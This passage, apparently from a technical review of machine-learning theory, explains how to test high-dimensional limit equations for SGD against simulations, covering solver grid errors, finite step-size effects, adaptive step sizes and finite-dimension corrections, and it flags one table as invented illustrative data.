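They compared this solver with gradient descent at d = 100 and n = 150, using four hidden units and labels that were pure noise. Averaging over 10,000 simulated runs reduced the random error of the average to a hundredth of the spread between runs. The grid spacing and the gradient descent step size were both 0.1. For one of the two starting configurations, they also solved the equations with other grid spacings.

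The errors from the two steps do not cancel when the steps are equal. Montanari and Urbani point out that the Euler solution with spacing 0.1 is not the infinite-dimension limit of gradient descent with step size 0.1. The two would still differ by an amount of order 0.1 if d were infinite. To isolate the effect of dimension, we need to refine the grid and the training step until neither affects the result, and then vary d. Their test used a single value of d, so it checks the equations and the solver but does not measure how the error falls with dimension. The simulations also used the Gaussian random functions, so they do not test how well these functions approximate a real network.

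With an Euler grid, two solutions at different spacings are enough to remove most of the error. If A(h) is the result with spacing h, then 2A(h/2) − A(h) cancels the part of the error proportional to h. A third, finer grid shows whether the error shrinks in proportion to h. *Dynamical mean field theory for models of confluent tissues and beyond* (2023) compares its solver with simulations and tests its dependence on the time step, for gradient descent in a model of tissue.

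Sampling M paths adds an error of order 1/√M, which refining the grid does not reduce. With 8,000 paths, the error is about one percent for a quantity whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean. This error is small compared with the spread between runs at d = 1,000, but large compared with a shift of order 1/d in the average. Reducing it to 1/d takes about d² paths, or a million at d = 1,000.

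### Setting up a fair comparison

The theory should start from the same overlaps as the simulation. At d = 100, a random start typically has an overlap of about 0.1 or −0.1 with the teacher, so equations that start from the average overlap, zero, can give a different curve from the simulation just because their starting points differ.

Differences in the starting overlap matter most near an unstable fixed point. In one-pass phase retrieval with γ = 0.05 and no label noise, a small overlap m grows like e^(2.8s), where s = γt. A run that starts at m = 0.04 is therefore ahead of one that starts at m = 0.01 by about 0.5 in s, or ten units of t. We can solve the equations separately for each run's measured starting overlaps, or choose starting weights that have exactly the desired overlaps. The second option is better for DMFT, where solving the equations for every run would take too long.

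Time units need equal care. Nishiyama and Imaizumi count batches of B examples and write the step size as η. Their ratio η/B is γ in this report's notation, and their time is γt. Mignacco and colleagues sum the gradients of all n examples instead of averaging them, and their loss is half the one used earlier for phase retrieval. One unit of their time is therefore n/(2d) units of gradient-flow time, or 1.5 units when n = 3d. A mistake in the time unit shifts the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic time axis by the same distance at every d, so it is easy to recognise.

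Each run should use a new teacher, data set, starting point and order of examples. If all runs share one data set, averaging over more runs does not remove the peculiarities of that data set. We should report the mean, median and standard deviation across runs. When a statistic concentrates, the mean and median differ only by about 1/d. A larger difference often means that the runs have split into groups, and the mean may not describe any of the groups.

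### The slope test

Repeating the comparison at several dimensions lets us check how two errors shrink with d. The standard deviation between runs should fall like 1/√d, because the random parts of the updates mostly cancel. The difference between the average over runs and the theory should fall faster, like 1/d. Averaging cancels the random deviations from the limit to first order, leaving terms proportional to their squares, which are of order 1/d. Corrections to the average step, such as the 2γ²r/d found for regression, are also of order 1/d.

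One-pass regression with γ = 1 and no label noise shows both the shift in the average and the variation between runs. The exact recursion multiplies the average of r by 1 − 1/d + 2/d² at each step. Starting from r = 1, the average at t = 1 is 0.3735 for d = 100 and 0.3684 for d = 1,000, compared with 0.3679 in the limit. The average therefore exceeds the limit by 0.0056 at d = 100 and by a tenth of that at d = 1,000. In a single run, each step multiplies r by about 1 − g²/d, where g is a standard Gaussian. After d steps, r has a standard deviation of about 0.37√(2/d), which is 0.052 at d = 100 and 0.016 at d = 1,000.

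The shift shrinks faster than the spread as d grows, so it becomes harder to measure. The average over S runs has a standard error equal to the spread divided by √S. Measuring the shift in this example to within 20 percent takes about 22d runs, or 2,200 at d = 100 and 22,000 at d = 1,000. It is therefore best to measure the shift at small d, provided d is large enough for higher powers of 1/d to be negligible.

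The following data are invented. Suppose an Euler-type DMFT solver gives an excess risk of 0.3960 with grid spacing 0.1, 0.3980 with 0.05 and 0.3990 with 0.025. The error halves each time, so the extrapolated value is 0.4000. Suppose also that we simulate 10,000 runs at each of four dimensions, with a training step small enough not to matter:

| d | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error of the mean | Shift from 0.4000 | Shift from 0.3960 |
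|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4083 | 0.0607 | 0.0006 | 0.0083 | 0.0123 |
| 200 | 0.4038 | 0.0421 | 0.0004 | 0.0038 | 0.0078 |
| 400 | 0.4022 | 0.0302 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0062 |
| 800 | 0.4009 | 0.0211 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.0049 |

We fit a straight line to the logarithm of the standard deviation against the logarithm of d. Its slope is −0.505 ± 0.005, close to the expected −½. We fit the shift from 0.4000 in the same way, but weight each point by the inverse square of its relative error because the points at large d are relatively noisier. The slope is −1.02 ± 0.09, which agrees with −1.

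With the coarsest grid, the shift from 0.3960 would have given a slope of −0.43, and we might have mistaken a solver error for a finite-size effect that falls like 1/√d. Fitting the shift itself with a + b/d avoids this mistake because a absorbs any error that does not depend on d. The fit gives a = −0.0001 ± 0.0002 for the extrapolated theory and a = 0.0039 ± 0.0002 for the coarse grid, which is nearly all of the solver error of 0.0040. It also works when noise makes a measured shift negative and its logarithm undefined.

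### How a wrong theory can match

A loss curve can agree with the theory even when the underlying statistics do not. In linear regression the excess loss is ½(q − 2m + 1), so q = m = 0.5 and q = 0.7, m = 0.6 both give 0.25. An error in q can therefore cancel an error in m. Comparing q and m separately, along with any other statistic the equations predict, reveals such errors.

Fitting a parameter to the simulation also weakens the test, because the fit can hide an error in the theory. In the phase-retrieval example, a run that starts at m = 0.01 reaches an overlap of order one after a time roughly proportional to log(1/0.01) divided by the growth rate. A theory whose growth rate is ten percent too high would predict the same time if we lowered its starting overlap to 0.0063. We can prevent this by measuring the overlap at the start of the run instead of fitting it to the later curve. If we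 have to fit a parameter, we can fit it at one value of the dimension and test the prediction at the others.

Diagonal linear networks are another case where the loss is not enough. These networks weight each input coordinate by the product of two trainable numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ. The output depends only on the products, but the curvature of the loss also depends on the individual factors. For isotropic inputs, the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, divided by d, is the average of uᵢ² + vᵢ². It is 2 if every uᵢ and vᵢ is 1, and 4.25 if every uᵢ is 2 and every vᵢ is ½, although the two networks have the same loss on any data.

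In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) predicted both the loss and this curvature for one-pass SGD. In 30 simulated runs at each of several dimensions, with γ = 0.1 and isotropic inputs, both quantities concentrated around their predicted curves as d increased. They also proved that over any fixed span of t, the largest gap between a single run and the theory is very likely to be at most of order d^(−ε), for any ε below ½. This bound is consistent with a spread of order 1/√d but does not separately estimate the smaller shift of the mean.

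To compute their theoretical curve, García Malaxechebarría and colleagues recover each statistic from an integral around a circle in the complex plane, as in the resolvent proof for regression. The circle's radius must be larger than every weight in the network. If it is too small, the prediction is wrong, most noticeably at t = 0, and if it is too large, the solver may overflow. They used a radius of 1.3 for the loss and 1.0 for the curvature, and they recommend calibrating it for each initialization. The exact integral is the same for any large enough radius, so the radius can be calibrated without fitting to the simulated loss, by checking the value at t = 0 and confirming that slightly different radii give the same curve.

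### Published comparisons

| Study | Model | Dimension and data | Runs | Quantities compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Urbani | Gaussian version of a network with four hidden units | d = 100, n = 150 | 10,000 | second-layer weights, training loss, correlation function |
| Mignacco and colleagues | phase retrieval, gradient descent | d = 1,000, n = 2,000 | 1,000 | overlap with the teacher |
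| Mignacco and colleagues | phase retrieval, persistent SGD | d = 1,000, n = 3,000 | 500 | overlap, training loss |
| Nishiyama and Imaizumi | logistic regression, SGD with batches of ten | d = 1,024, n = 2,048 | 10 | training and test classification error |
| García Malaxechebarría and colleagues | diagonal linear network, one-pass SGD | several values of d, new data at each step | 30 | loss, curvature |

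These comparisons rest mainly on plots that show theory and simulation together. Mignacco and colleagues describe the agreement as very good but do not quantify the gap, and neither do Nishiyama and Imaizumi. The logistic-regression experiment could not have detected a shift of order 1/d, because with ten runs the standard error of the mean is almost a third of the spread between runs. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues plotted the gap in one experiment, at d = 100 after 20d steps. In that experiment, homogenized SGD became more accurate than stochastic gradient flow as the step size grew.

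Mignacco and colleagues used DMFT in their phase-retrieval study. In their simulations, gradient descent often became trapped before it recovered the teacher, while noisier methods, including ordinary and persistent SGD, escaped more often. Ordinary SGD drew a new random half of the data at every step, while persistent SGD kept each example in or out of the batch for some time before switching it. With d = 1,000, n = 3d and an initial overlap of 0.2, the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷ by time 1,000 in 9 percent of runs with gradient descent, 30 percent with ordinary SGD and 99 percent with persistent SGD.

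This difference could have been caused by finite d or by the step size of 0.01. The DMFT equations describe infinite d and an infinitely small step, so an effect that also appears in their solution cannot be due to finite d or a finite step. The predicted average overlap for gradient descent at n = 2d closely matched the simulations for initial overlaps of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. The prediction for persistent SGD also matched, at n = 3d and an initial overlap of 0.7. Mignacco and colleagues concluded that neither finite size nor finite step size explained the difference.

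The evidence supports that conclusion well for the trapping of gradient descent, but less well for the ranking of the three methods. The DMFT comparisons used different values of n/d for gradient descent and persistent SGD, and started both methods closer to the teacher than in the runs that produced the ranking. In a further simulation at n = 3d with an initial overlap of 0.2, reducing the step size from 0.01 to 0.0001 made the curves for ordinary SGD collapse onto those for gradient descent, while the curves for persistent SGD remained different. The advantage of ordinary SGD is therefore an effect of finite step size, unlike that of persistent SGD.

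The simulated average matches the prediction, but individual runs differ widely. On a single data set with n = 2d and d = 1,000, some runs of gradient descent had recovered the teacher by time 10, while others that started closer to it were still stuck. Testing whether these differences vanish as d grows would require measuring the spread between runs at several values of d.

Mignacco and colleagues ran simulations from random starts with n = 2.5d and plotted the median overlap over 100 runs at each of d = 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. Under gradient descent, the overlap stayed on a plateau whose height fell as d grew, because the initial overlap was only a finite-size effect. Persistent SGD recovered the teacher at all four dimensions, after a time consistent with growth like log d.

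## Errors from finite step size

A finite step size can cause two kinds of prediction error, neither of which goes away as d goes to infinity. The limiting equations may leave out gradient noise that the actual steps are large enough to produce, as gradient flow does. Or they may include the wrong kind of noise, which can happen when a continuous random process replaces SGD's discrete steps.

### Population drift and corrector

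In the general theorem for one-pass SGD with step size δ, the average change in a summary statistic u has two parts. Gradient flow contributes −∇Φ·∇u, where Φ is the test loss, and gradient noise contributes (δ/2) Tr(V∇²u), where V is the noise covariance. Ben Arous and colleagues call these terms the population drift and the population corrector.

Only the corrector contains the step size δ. For the squared length of the weights, the corrector is δ Tr V. Tr V is typically of order d, so the corrector stays non-zero in the limit at the critical step size γ/d and vanishes if δ shrinks faster. For other statistics too, if the equations have a limit at one scaling of δ, any δ that shrinks faster gives the same drift with no corrector. The corrector can therefore be non-zero at only one scaling, and the equations may have no limit if δ shrinks more slowly than that.

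A statistic that is linear in the weights, such as the overlap with the teacher, has no corrector because its second derivatives are zero. Gradient noise can still affect the overlap by changing the length of the weight vector, which is how it creates the ceiling on γ in phase retrieval.

The spiked matrix model, in which the student fits wwᵀ to noisy copies of λw⋆w⋆ᵀ, shows how much the corrector can change. Let q⊥ = q − m² be the squared length of the part of w orthogonal to w⋆. With step size γ/d and the clock s = γt, the limit is

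dm/ds = 4m(λ − q),

dq⊥/ds = −8q q⊥ + 8γq.

The corrector is the term 8γq. Without it, q⊥ decays to zero and m² approaches λ, so gradient flow recovers the direction of w⋆ exactly for any positive λ, provided m starts nonzero.

With the corrector, q⊥ settles at γ instead. This adds a fixed point at m = 0 and q⊥ = γ, where the student has non-zero length but no overlap with w⋆. The informative fixed points now have m² = λ − γ, so they exist only if λ > γ. Below this threshold, the uninformative point is stable and the student learns nothing about w⋆. Above it, the cosine of the angle between w and w⋆ approaches √(1 − γ/λ). For λ = 2, this cosine is 0.71 at γ = 1 and 0.97 at γ = 0.1. Lowering γ makes weaker signals learnable, but SGD then needs more steps, and so more examples, to cover the same interval of s. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues at d = 1,500, the overlap kept returning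 to zero for λ = 0.8 and moved away from zero for λ = 1.2.

If the observations are arrays with three indices instead of two, even a good start can fail. The limit becomes

dm/ds = 6m(λm − q²),

dq⊥/ds = −12q²(q⊥ − γ).

The informative fixed points now satisfy (m² + γ)² = λm. For γ = 1, this has solutions only if λ is at least 3.08. At λ = 4, the solutions are m = 0.30, which is unstable and acts as a barrier to learning, and m = 1, which is stable. A student that starts with q⊥ = 1 and an overlap of 0.2 is below the barrier and loses that overlap, although the signal is strong enough to learn. At γ = 0.1, with q⊥ starting at 0.1, the barrier drops from 0.30 to 0.0025. Gradient flow has no such barrier.

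### How large a step can be

In isotropic regression, the excess risk r converges to zero under gradient flow. In the full limit derived earlier, which is stable only for γ < 2, r converges to γσ²/(2 − γ). This is about 0.05σ² at γ = 0.1 and 3σ² at γ = 1.5. In rescaled time s = γt, r approaches its final value at rate 2 under gradient flow and 2 − γ in the full limit.

The two predictions also differ without label noise, although both end at zero. The ratio of the full limit to gradient flow is e^(γs), so at γ = 0.1 the full limit is 11 percent higher at s = 1 and 2.7 times as high at s = 10. On a logarithmic plot, the same step size can therefore produce a small gap early in training and a large one later.

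For inputs with covariance K, the corresponding bound comes from the Volterra kernel, whose total area must be below 1 for the risk to stay bounded. The area is

γ² ∫₀^∞ (1/d) Tr(K²e^(−2γKt)) dt = γ Tr(K)/(2d).

The bound is therefore γ Tr(K)/d < 2, which reduces to γ < 2 for K = I.

Gradient noise makes this bound much tighter than the one for the average weights. Each step multiplies the average weight error by I − (γ/d)K, so the average diverges only if γλ_max/d exceeds 2. The ratio of the two bounds is Tr(K)/λ_max, the intrinsic dimension. If the intrinsic dimension is 1,000, the step size at which SGD starts to diverge is 1,000 times smaller than the one at which its average weights do.

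For multi-pass SGD on least squares, Paquette and colleagues also found a critical step size at which the rate of convergence changes. Suppose there is no label noise and n > d. At small γ, the training loss decays roughly like e^(−2γλ₋t), where λ₋ is the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance. This holds as long as the kernel, multiplied by e^(2γλ₋t), has an area below 1. For isotropic inputs with n = 2d, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives an area of 0.56γ, so the critical step size is γ = 1.78. Between 1.78 and 2, the loss still converges, but gradient noise makes the rate slower, and the rate falls to zero at γ = 2.

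### Jumps instead of diffusion

A continuous model of SGD that includes gradient noise can still be inaccurate if the noise has the wrong distribution. The usual model, the stochastic modified equation (also called the stochastic gradient flow, as in Nishiyama and Imaizumi), matches only SGD's average motion and noise covariance. Fan and Wang compared the high-dimensional limits of SGD and this equation for multi-index models, in which the label depends on the input through a few projections.

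For a student with one weight vector and one example per step, the SGD limit gives the output on a typical training example as

r(t) = z(t) − γ Σⱼ R_θ(t, tⱼ) e(tⱼ).

As in the earlier DMFT equations, z is the output on an unused input, e the derivative of the loss and R_θ the response function. The sum now runs only over the times tⱼ at which SGD has used this example, with e taken just before each update. SGD picks examples at random, so the number of times it uses a given example in one epoch, or n steps, has a Poisson distribution with mean 1. It therefore uses 37 percent of the examples once and another 37 percent not at all.

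The diffusion replaces the number of times SGD visits each example with a Gaussian variable that has the same mean and variance. After one epoch, this variable is negative for 16 percent of the examples, as if SGD had, on balance, performed gradient ascent on them.

In linear regression, the losses depend only on the mean and variance of the number of visits, so the error cancels, which is why diffusions can predict the loss at large step sizes. In a nonlinear model, the losses also depend on higher moments. The difference also disappears as n/d goes to infinity at fixed t, because SGD then almost never returns to an example. If γ goes to zero with γt fixed, SGD visits each example many times with little effect each time, and both limits approach gradient flow on the training loss.

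Fan and Wang tested these predictions with n = 8,000, d = 10,000 and a ridge penalty, using one example per step and averaging ten runs. The two nonlinear tests used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear for larger ones. Its bounded slope allowed a step size of γ = 3, at which linear regression would diverge. In both nonlinear tests, they ran four epochs of SGD or the diffusion, then ran gradient flow until it converged.

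| Model | γ | SGD compared with the diffusion | After gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | 0.8 | same weight norm, overlap and training loss; different distribution of training outputs | – |
| Tanh activation, Huber loss | 3 | norm and overlap diverge | the gap closes |
| Sine activation, Huber loss | 3 | norm and overlap diverge | the gap remains; SGD has a higher overlap and a smaller norm |

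The theory predicted the differences in all three tests, so they are not chance results of particular runs. In the tanh model, the two processes probably reached similar minima of the training loss but moved around them differently. In the sine model, they seem to have reached minima of different quality, and the diffusion would give the wrong final test error. Each nonlinear model had only one such test, at a large step size, so it is unclear how common a lasting gap is.

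In the tanh model, Fan and Wang also compared step sizes γ of 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5 at matched values of γt. The diffusion was accurate at 0.5 and became less accurate as γ increased. SGD with batches of 20 gave nearly the same curves as SGD with single examples when the ratio of step size to batch size was the same. The exact limit is also faster to solve than the diffusion, because each sampled path contains only a few jumps.

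### Moment equations for finite steps

Small networks may have no useful high-dimensional limit, and large ones may have no known set of closed equations. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, instead follow the mean w̄ and the covariance matrix S of the weights across many runs. Their equations apply to networks of any size. Expanding the change over one step of size η to second order gives, in place of the ordinary derivative in gradient-flow time τ, the operator

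D = d/dτ + (η/2) d²/dτ².

Let L be the loss on a random batch, g its gradient and H its matrix of second derivatives, all evaluated at w̄. With angle brackets for averages over batches, the equations are

Dw̄ = −∇[⟨L⟩ + ½ Tr(S⟨H⟩)],

DS = −(S⟨H⟩ + ⟨H⟩S) + η⟨HSH⟩ + η Cov(g) + (terms with third derivatives),

where the gradient in the first equation treats S as constant. Because the runs are spread out, their average gradient differs from the gradient at their average position. The extra term in the first equation pushes the mean toward regions of lower curvature. The derivation drops terms of order η² and assumes that the weights are close to Gaussian across runs.

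The largest effect of finite steps comes from the term η⟨HSH⟩. If every batch has the same curvature h in some direction, the right-hand side of the equation for the variance S in that direction is (ηh² − 2h)S plus gradient noise. The variance grows if h exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. With full-batch training, the stochastic modified equation has no such threshold because its noise is zero and it reduces to gradient flow.

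The threshold is lower if the curvature varies between batches. In isotropic regression with one example per step, H is xxᵀ and η is γ/d. Taking the trace of the second equation shows that the variance grows when γ exceeds 2d/(d + 2), and the exact recursion for r gives the same limit. If H always equalled its average, the limit would be 2d. Nearly all of the instability here therefore comes from variation between examples, which a diffusion can represent. In full-batch training, all of the instability comes from overshooting, which the diffusion does not capture.

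The equations also describe the edge of stability, a common pattern in full-batch training in which the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Training tends to increase the curvature. Once the largest curvature passes 2/η, the variance in the sharpest direction grows, and the extra term in the equation for w̄ pushes the curvature back down. Gradient flow also tends to increase the curvature, but it lacks the effect that reduces it.

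Schmid and Murray tested the moment equations on an eight-weight deep linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. They trained 800 copies from the same starting weights, on a task that took the network past two saddle points. With small steps or large batches, gradient flow and the moment equations both predicted the average loss well. With large steps and small batches, the moment equations were much more accurate, and only they predicted the average direction of the updates throughout training.

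The predicted variance rose and fell at the right times, as the network passed each saddle point, but its peaks were too high. The excess grew as the batches got smaller and the distribution of the weights became less Gaussian. In a second test, on a small nonlinear network that classified handwritten zeros and ones, the equations predicted the mean weights of 256 copies over 200 steps to within sampling error. They predicted the total variance to within 10 percent at low and moderate noise, but not at high noise, where a few runs had extreme losses.

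The equations cannot always track a network's training through an instability. In an example with one weight, gradient descent with a large step escaped from a sharp minimum. The predicted variance correctly began to diverge there, but Schmid and Murray had to restart the solution from the simulated mean and variance to continue past the escape.

### Steps that adapt during training

Many training methods adjust the step size using past gradients, so γ becomes another quantity to predict. Mackenzie (2024), in *Analyses of High-dimensional Stochastic Algorithms*, proves a limit for one-pass methods whose step size depends on past losses and gradient norms. These losses and norms are sums over many directions, so they concentrate, and the risk and step size both follow deterministic equations.

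These equations can show why one step-size rule works better than another. For least squares without label noise, the Polyak rule minimises the distance to the teacher at each moment, which gives γ = 1/(Tr(K)/d), half the stability bound. Exact line search minimises the risk at each moment. In the earlier example, where half the eigenvalues of K are 1.9 and half are 0.1, the Polyak rule again gives γ = 1, so the risk eventually decays like e^(−0.19t). Line search settles at γ = 0.11, and the risk decays like e^(−0.022t), almost nine times more slowly. Large steps speed up learning in the slow directions, but they also add noise in the directions with large eigenvalues. This noise raises the risk at once, so line search takes small steps. Mackenzie proves that line search's disadvantage can be arbitrarily large.

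AdaGrad-Norm sets its step size by dividing a constant by the square root of the accumulated squared gradient norms. Without label noise, the step size levels off if the total risk over training is finite, and otherwise keeps shrinking. With power-law data, either can happen, depending on the exponents.

Normalised SGD gives every update the same length, so its effective step size grows as the gradient shrinks. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) studies this method in a random-feature model with power-law data. In the limit of small steps, the weights follow the same path as under gradient flow but at a different speed. If the loss under gradient flow falls like τ^(−a), where τ is gradient-flow time, the squared gradient norm falls like τ^(−a−1), so τ grows at a rate proportional to τ^((a+1)/2) per step. For a < 1, the loss then falls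 like t^(−2a/(1−a)), where t counts steps, so an exponent of ½ becomes 2. For a = 1 the decay is exponential, and for a > 1 the equation gives zero loss after a finite time.

No real run can do this, because its effective step size eventually becomes too large. In the simulations of Lavie and colleagues, the loss followed the small-step prediction until the effective step size reached 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature. The effective step size then settled near a constant. With small batches and enough features, this constant is about 2B/(dμ), where B is the batch size and μ the average eigenvalue. A step of size η on a batch average corresponds to γ = ηd/B, so normalised SGD ends up at the Volterra bound γμ = 2. With large batches, the effective step size ends up at 2/λ_max instead. If there are fewer features than input dimensions, the student cannot fully fit the teacher, and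 the remaining error keeps the gradient from shrinking further. Experiments with linearised image-recognition networks also showed the early acceleration and its breakdown.

For normalised SGD, a good match early in training is therefore no evidence that a small-step theory will work later. The small-step solution predicts when the effective step size will reach the limit, which gives a good estimate of when the theory will fail.

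### Recognising a step-size error

The error from a finite step size persists as d grows with γ fixed, but shrinks as γ decreases with the training time s = γt fixed. One-pass isotropic regression shows both behaviors. The table gives its average excess risk at s = 1, starting from r = 1 with σ² = 1. Gradient flow predicts 0.1353 in every row.

| γ | Exact average, d = 100 | Exact average, d = 1,000 | Full limit |
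|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4029 | 0.4016 | 0.4014 |
| 0.2 | 0.2584 | 0.2581 | 0.2580 |
| 0.1 | 0.1944 | 0.1943 | 0.1943 |

At γ = 0.4, increasing d tenfold reduces the gap from gradient flow by only half a percent, from 0.2675 to 0.2662. At d = 1,000, reducing γ to 0.2 more than halves this gap, to 0.123, and reducing γ to 0.1 lowers it to 0.059. By contrast, the gap between the exact average and the full limit falls about tenfold when d increases tenfold.

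Runs with different step sizes γ must be compared at the same γt rather than after the same number of steps. If we halve γ but keep the number of steps the same, training stops at half the value of s, and the curves may differ simply because one student has learned less.

A missing corrector and the wrong noise distribution both produce these two signs. With reused data, we can tell them apart by solving the equations for SGD, the diffusion and gradient flow at the same γ. If the SGD equations match the simulation but the diffusion does not, the cause is the wrong noise distribution. In a linear model, we cannot detect this error from the losses, so we have to compare the distributions of the training outputs.

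Near a threshold, the error may not shrink smoothly as the step size γ decreases. In the spiked matrix model with λ = 0.5, gradient flow predicts perfect alignment with the teacher, a cosine of 1. From a random start, the actual cosine stays at zero when γ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because both values exceed λ, but it can reach 0.45 at γ = 0.4. Someone who tried only 0.8 and 0.6 would see no improvement and might wrongly rule out the step size as the cause.

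## Errors from finite dimension

Equations that include the right gradient noise still describe infinite d. The error from using them at finite d usually shrinks as d grows, but the d needed for a small error varies widely. In regression at a moderate step size, the average risk is within about 2 percent of its limit with 100 inputs. A network that starts near an unstable fixed point may need thousands of inputs, and in some networks the spread between runs doesn't shrink as d grows.

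### Regression near the stability limit

The average excess risk in one-pass isotropic regression follows an exact recursion. Setting its new value equal to the old one gives the final average at any d:

r = γσ²/(2 − γ(1 + 2/d)).

The 2/d comes from the small term that the limit drops. It arises because an input with a large component along the weight error produces a large error and also tends to be long, so the step is more likely to overshoot. With σ² = 1, the formula gives:

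| γ | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.002 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.19 | 3.02 | 3 |
| 1.9 | infinite | 30.6 | 19.8 | 19 |

For large d the relative error is about 2γ/((2 − γ)d), which is 2/d at γ = 1 and 38/d at γ = 1.9. An error below 10 percent requires d > 22 at γ = 1 and d > 418 at γ = 1.9. At γ = 1.9 the average diverges for every d up to 38, although the infinite-dimension theory gives a finite risk.

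A divergent average does not mean that typical runs diverge. Without label noise, each step multiplies r by the random factor

1 − (γ/d)g²(2 − γ‖x‖²/d),

where g is the component of the input along the weight error. The factor exceeds 1 when ‖x‖²/d is above 2/γ, or 1.05 at γ = 1.9. At d = 38 more than a third of inputs are that long. The average of r depends on the average factor, but a typical run depends on the average logarithm of the factor, which is lower.

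The average of r can be much larger than its value in a typical run. Suppose, for example, that each step multiplies r by 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average of r grows 131-fold in 100 steps. A typical run has 50 steps of each kind, which together multiply r by 0.000014. Most of the average comes from runs with about 76 or more increases, and only about one run in ten million has that many. An average over 10,000 simulated runs would almost certainly miss these runs and be far too low.

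The effect is milder in regression. At d = 38 and γ = 1.9, the average factor is exactly 1, but r shrinks by about 3 percent per unit of t in a typical run without label noise.

Label noise keeps r from shrinking to zero. In *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020) proved that for a range of step sizes above the stability limit, the weights still settle into a stationary distribution, but its variance is infinite. The probability that a weight exceeds a large value u falls like u^(−α), and α drops to 2 when γ(1 + 2/d) = 2. The inputs are Gaussian, so the power law comes from repeated multiplication by random factors. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) points out that such tails can arise even from data that take only finitely many values.

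Because the weights have heavy tails and r is quadratic in them, the variance of r between runs is finite only if α is above 4. At γ = 1.9, this requires d to be at least 44. For d from 39 to 43, r has a finite average but an infinite variance, so the usual standard error is meaningless. The median over runs is more reliable there, although it estimates a different quantity.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues ran each simulation at d = 100 on a fixed data set 1,600 times. The estimated α fell as the ratio of step size to batch size rose, and sometimes dropped below 1, where even the mean of the weights does not exist. With RMSProp, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, most estimates stayed near 2, the value their estimator gives for Gaussian fluctuations.

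### Expanding around the limit

Nonlinear networks rarely have an exact recursion for the average, but we can expand around the infinite-dimension solution. Barber and colleagues did this for two-layer networks in 1996. In the present notation, they wrote each overlap a as

a = a₀ + √(γ/d) â + (γ/d) a₁,

where a₀ is the limit, â is a random deviation with mean zero, and a₁ is a shift in the average. The powers follow from the same step count as before, now with d/γ steps of size γ/d in one unit of s = γt. The random changes add up to order √(γ/d), and products of two such deviations, which do not average to zero, are of order γ/d.

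One step changes a by (γ/d)(F_a + γG_a), where F_a comes from the gradient and G_a from the squared length of the update. Barber and colleagues assumed that γ is small, so the limit is gradient flow. With F̄_a for the average of F_a over a new example, it is

da₀/ds = F̄_a.

Let C_ab be the average of the product of the deviations â and b̂. Inserting the expansion into the update and collecting terms of the same order gives

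dC_ab/ds = Σ_c [C_ac ∂F̄_b/∂c + C_bc ∂F̄_a/∂c] + Cov(F_a, F_b).

The covariance on the right is the new randomness that each example adds. The sum describes how the limiting equations stretch or shrink deviations that already exist. The shift obeys

da₁/ds = Σ_b b₁ ∂F̄_a/∂b + ½ Σ_bc C_bc ∂²F̄_a/∂b∂c + B_a − ½ d²a₀/ds².

The second-derivative term appears because runs spread out around the limit, as in the moment equations for finite steps. B_a is the 1/d part of the average of G_a and reflects the correlation between the input's length and the error. The last term corrects for replacing discrete steps with a derivative.

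Regression without label noise is an easy case to check. For r(0) = 1, the limit is r₀ = e^(−2s). A single example changes r in proportion to F = −2rg², where g is a standard Gaussian, so the variance of F is 8r². The first equation becomes dC/ds = −4C + 8e^(−4s), whose solution is C = 8s e^(−4s). The standard deviation of r is therefore √(8γs/d) times its average, or 9 percent of the average at γ = 0.1, d = 100 and s = 1.

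The shift is zero in this example because the second derivative of F̄ is zero and B = 2r₀ cancels ½ d²r₀/ds². The gap of 0.0056 found earlier at γ = 1 and d = 100 therefore comes entirely from terms that the small-γ expansion leaves out.

For the test loss ℒ, the two kinds of deviation combine into a correction of (γ/d)ℒ₁, where

ℒ₁ = Σ_a a₁ ∂ℒ/∂a + ½ Σ_ab C_ab ∂²ℒ/∂a∂b.

Barber and colleagues calculated this correction for a student with two hidden units and a teacher with one. One student unit eventually copies the teacher's unit while the other shrinks to zero. They compared two starting points:

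| Start | Non-zero starting overlaps | Plateau | d needed for a correction below 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Q₁₁ = 0.2, Q₂₂ = 0.1, R₁₁ = 0.1 | hardly any | about 25γ |
| Nearly symmetric | Q₁₁ = 0.1 | long | about 50,000γ |

For the same student and teacher at γ = 0.1, the required dimension is about 3 from the asymmetric start and 5,000 from the other. The published simulations, at d = 10 and γ = 0.1, cover only the asymmetric start, so the figure of 50,000γ for the other start is based only on the expansion.

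### How instability amplifies small differences

On the plateau the student's two hidden units behave almost alike, and this symmetric state is unstable. Suppose a small deviation from it grows at rate μ and new examples add variance at rate D. Then

dC/ds = 2μC + D,

so the standard deviation grows like e^(μs). Two runs that differ only slightly when they reach the plateau can therefore be far apart when they leave it.

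The shift in the average, a₁, can grow even faster, like e^(2μs), because its equation contains C multiplied by a second derivative. The random part and the shift become comparable when √(γ/d) e^(μs) reaches order one, and the expansion then fails. Increasing d a hundredfold delays this by only log(100)/(2μ), or about 2.3/μ.

Random starting weights make the problem hard to avoid because their overlaps with the teacher are of order 1/√d. Raising d therefore also makes the start more symmetric and the plateau longer. Barber and colleagues found that the corrections diverge as the start approaches perfect symmetry. If the start is perfectly symmetric, only the noise in a real run can break the symmetry.

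They also examined how runs differ when the symmetry breaks, using two student units and two teacher units. Around s = 20, the overlaps of the two student units with the same teacher unit became strongly anticorrelated across runs. In runs where one student unit was ahead in learning that teacher unit, the other was behind.

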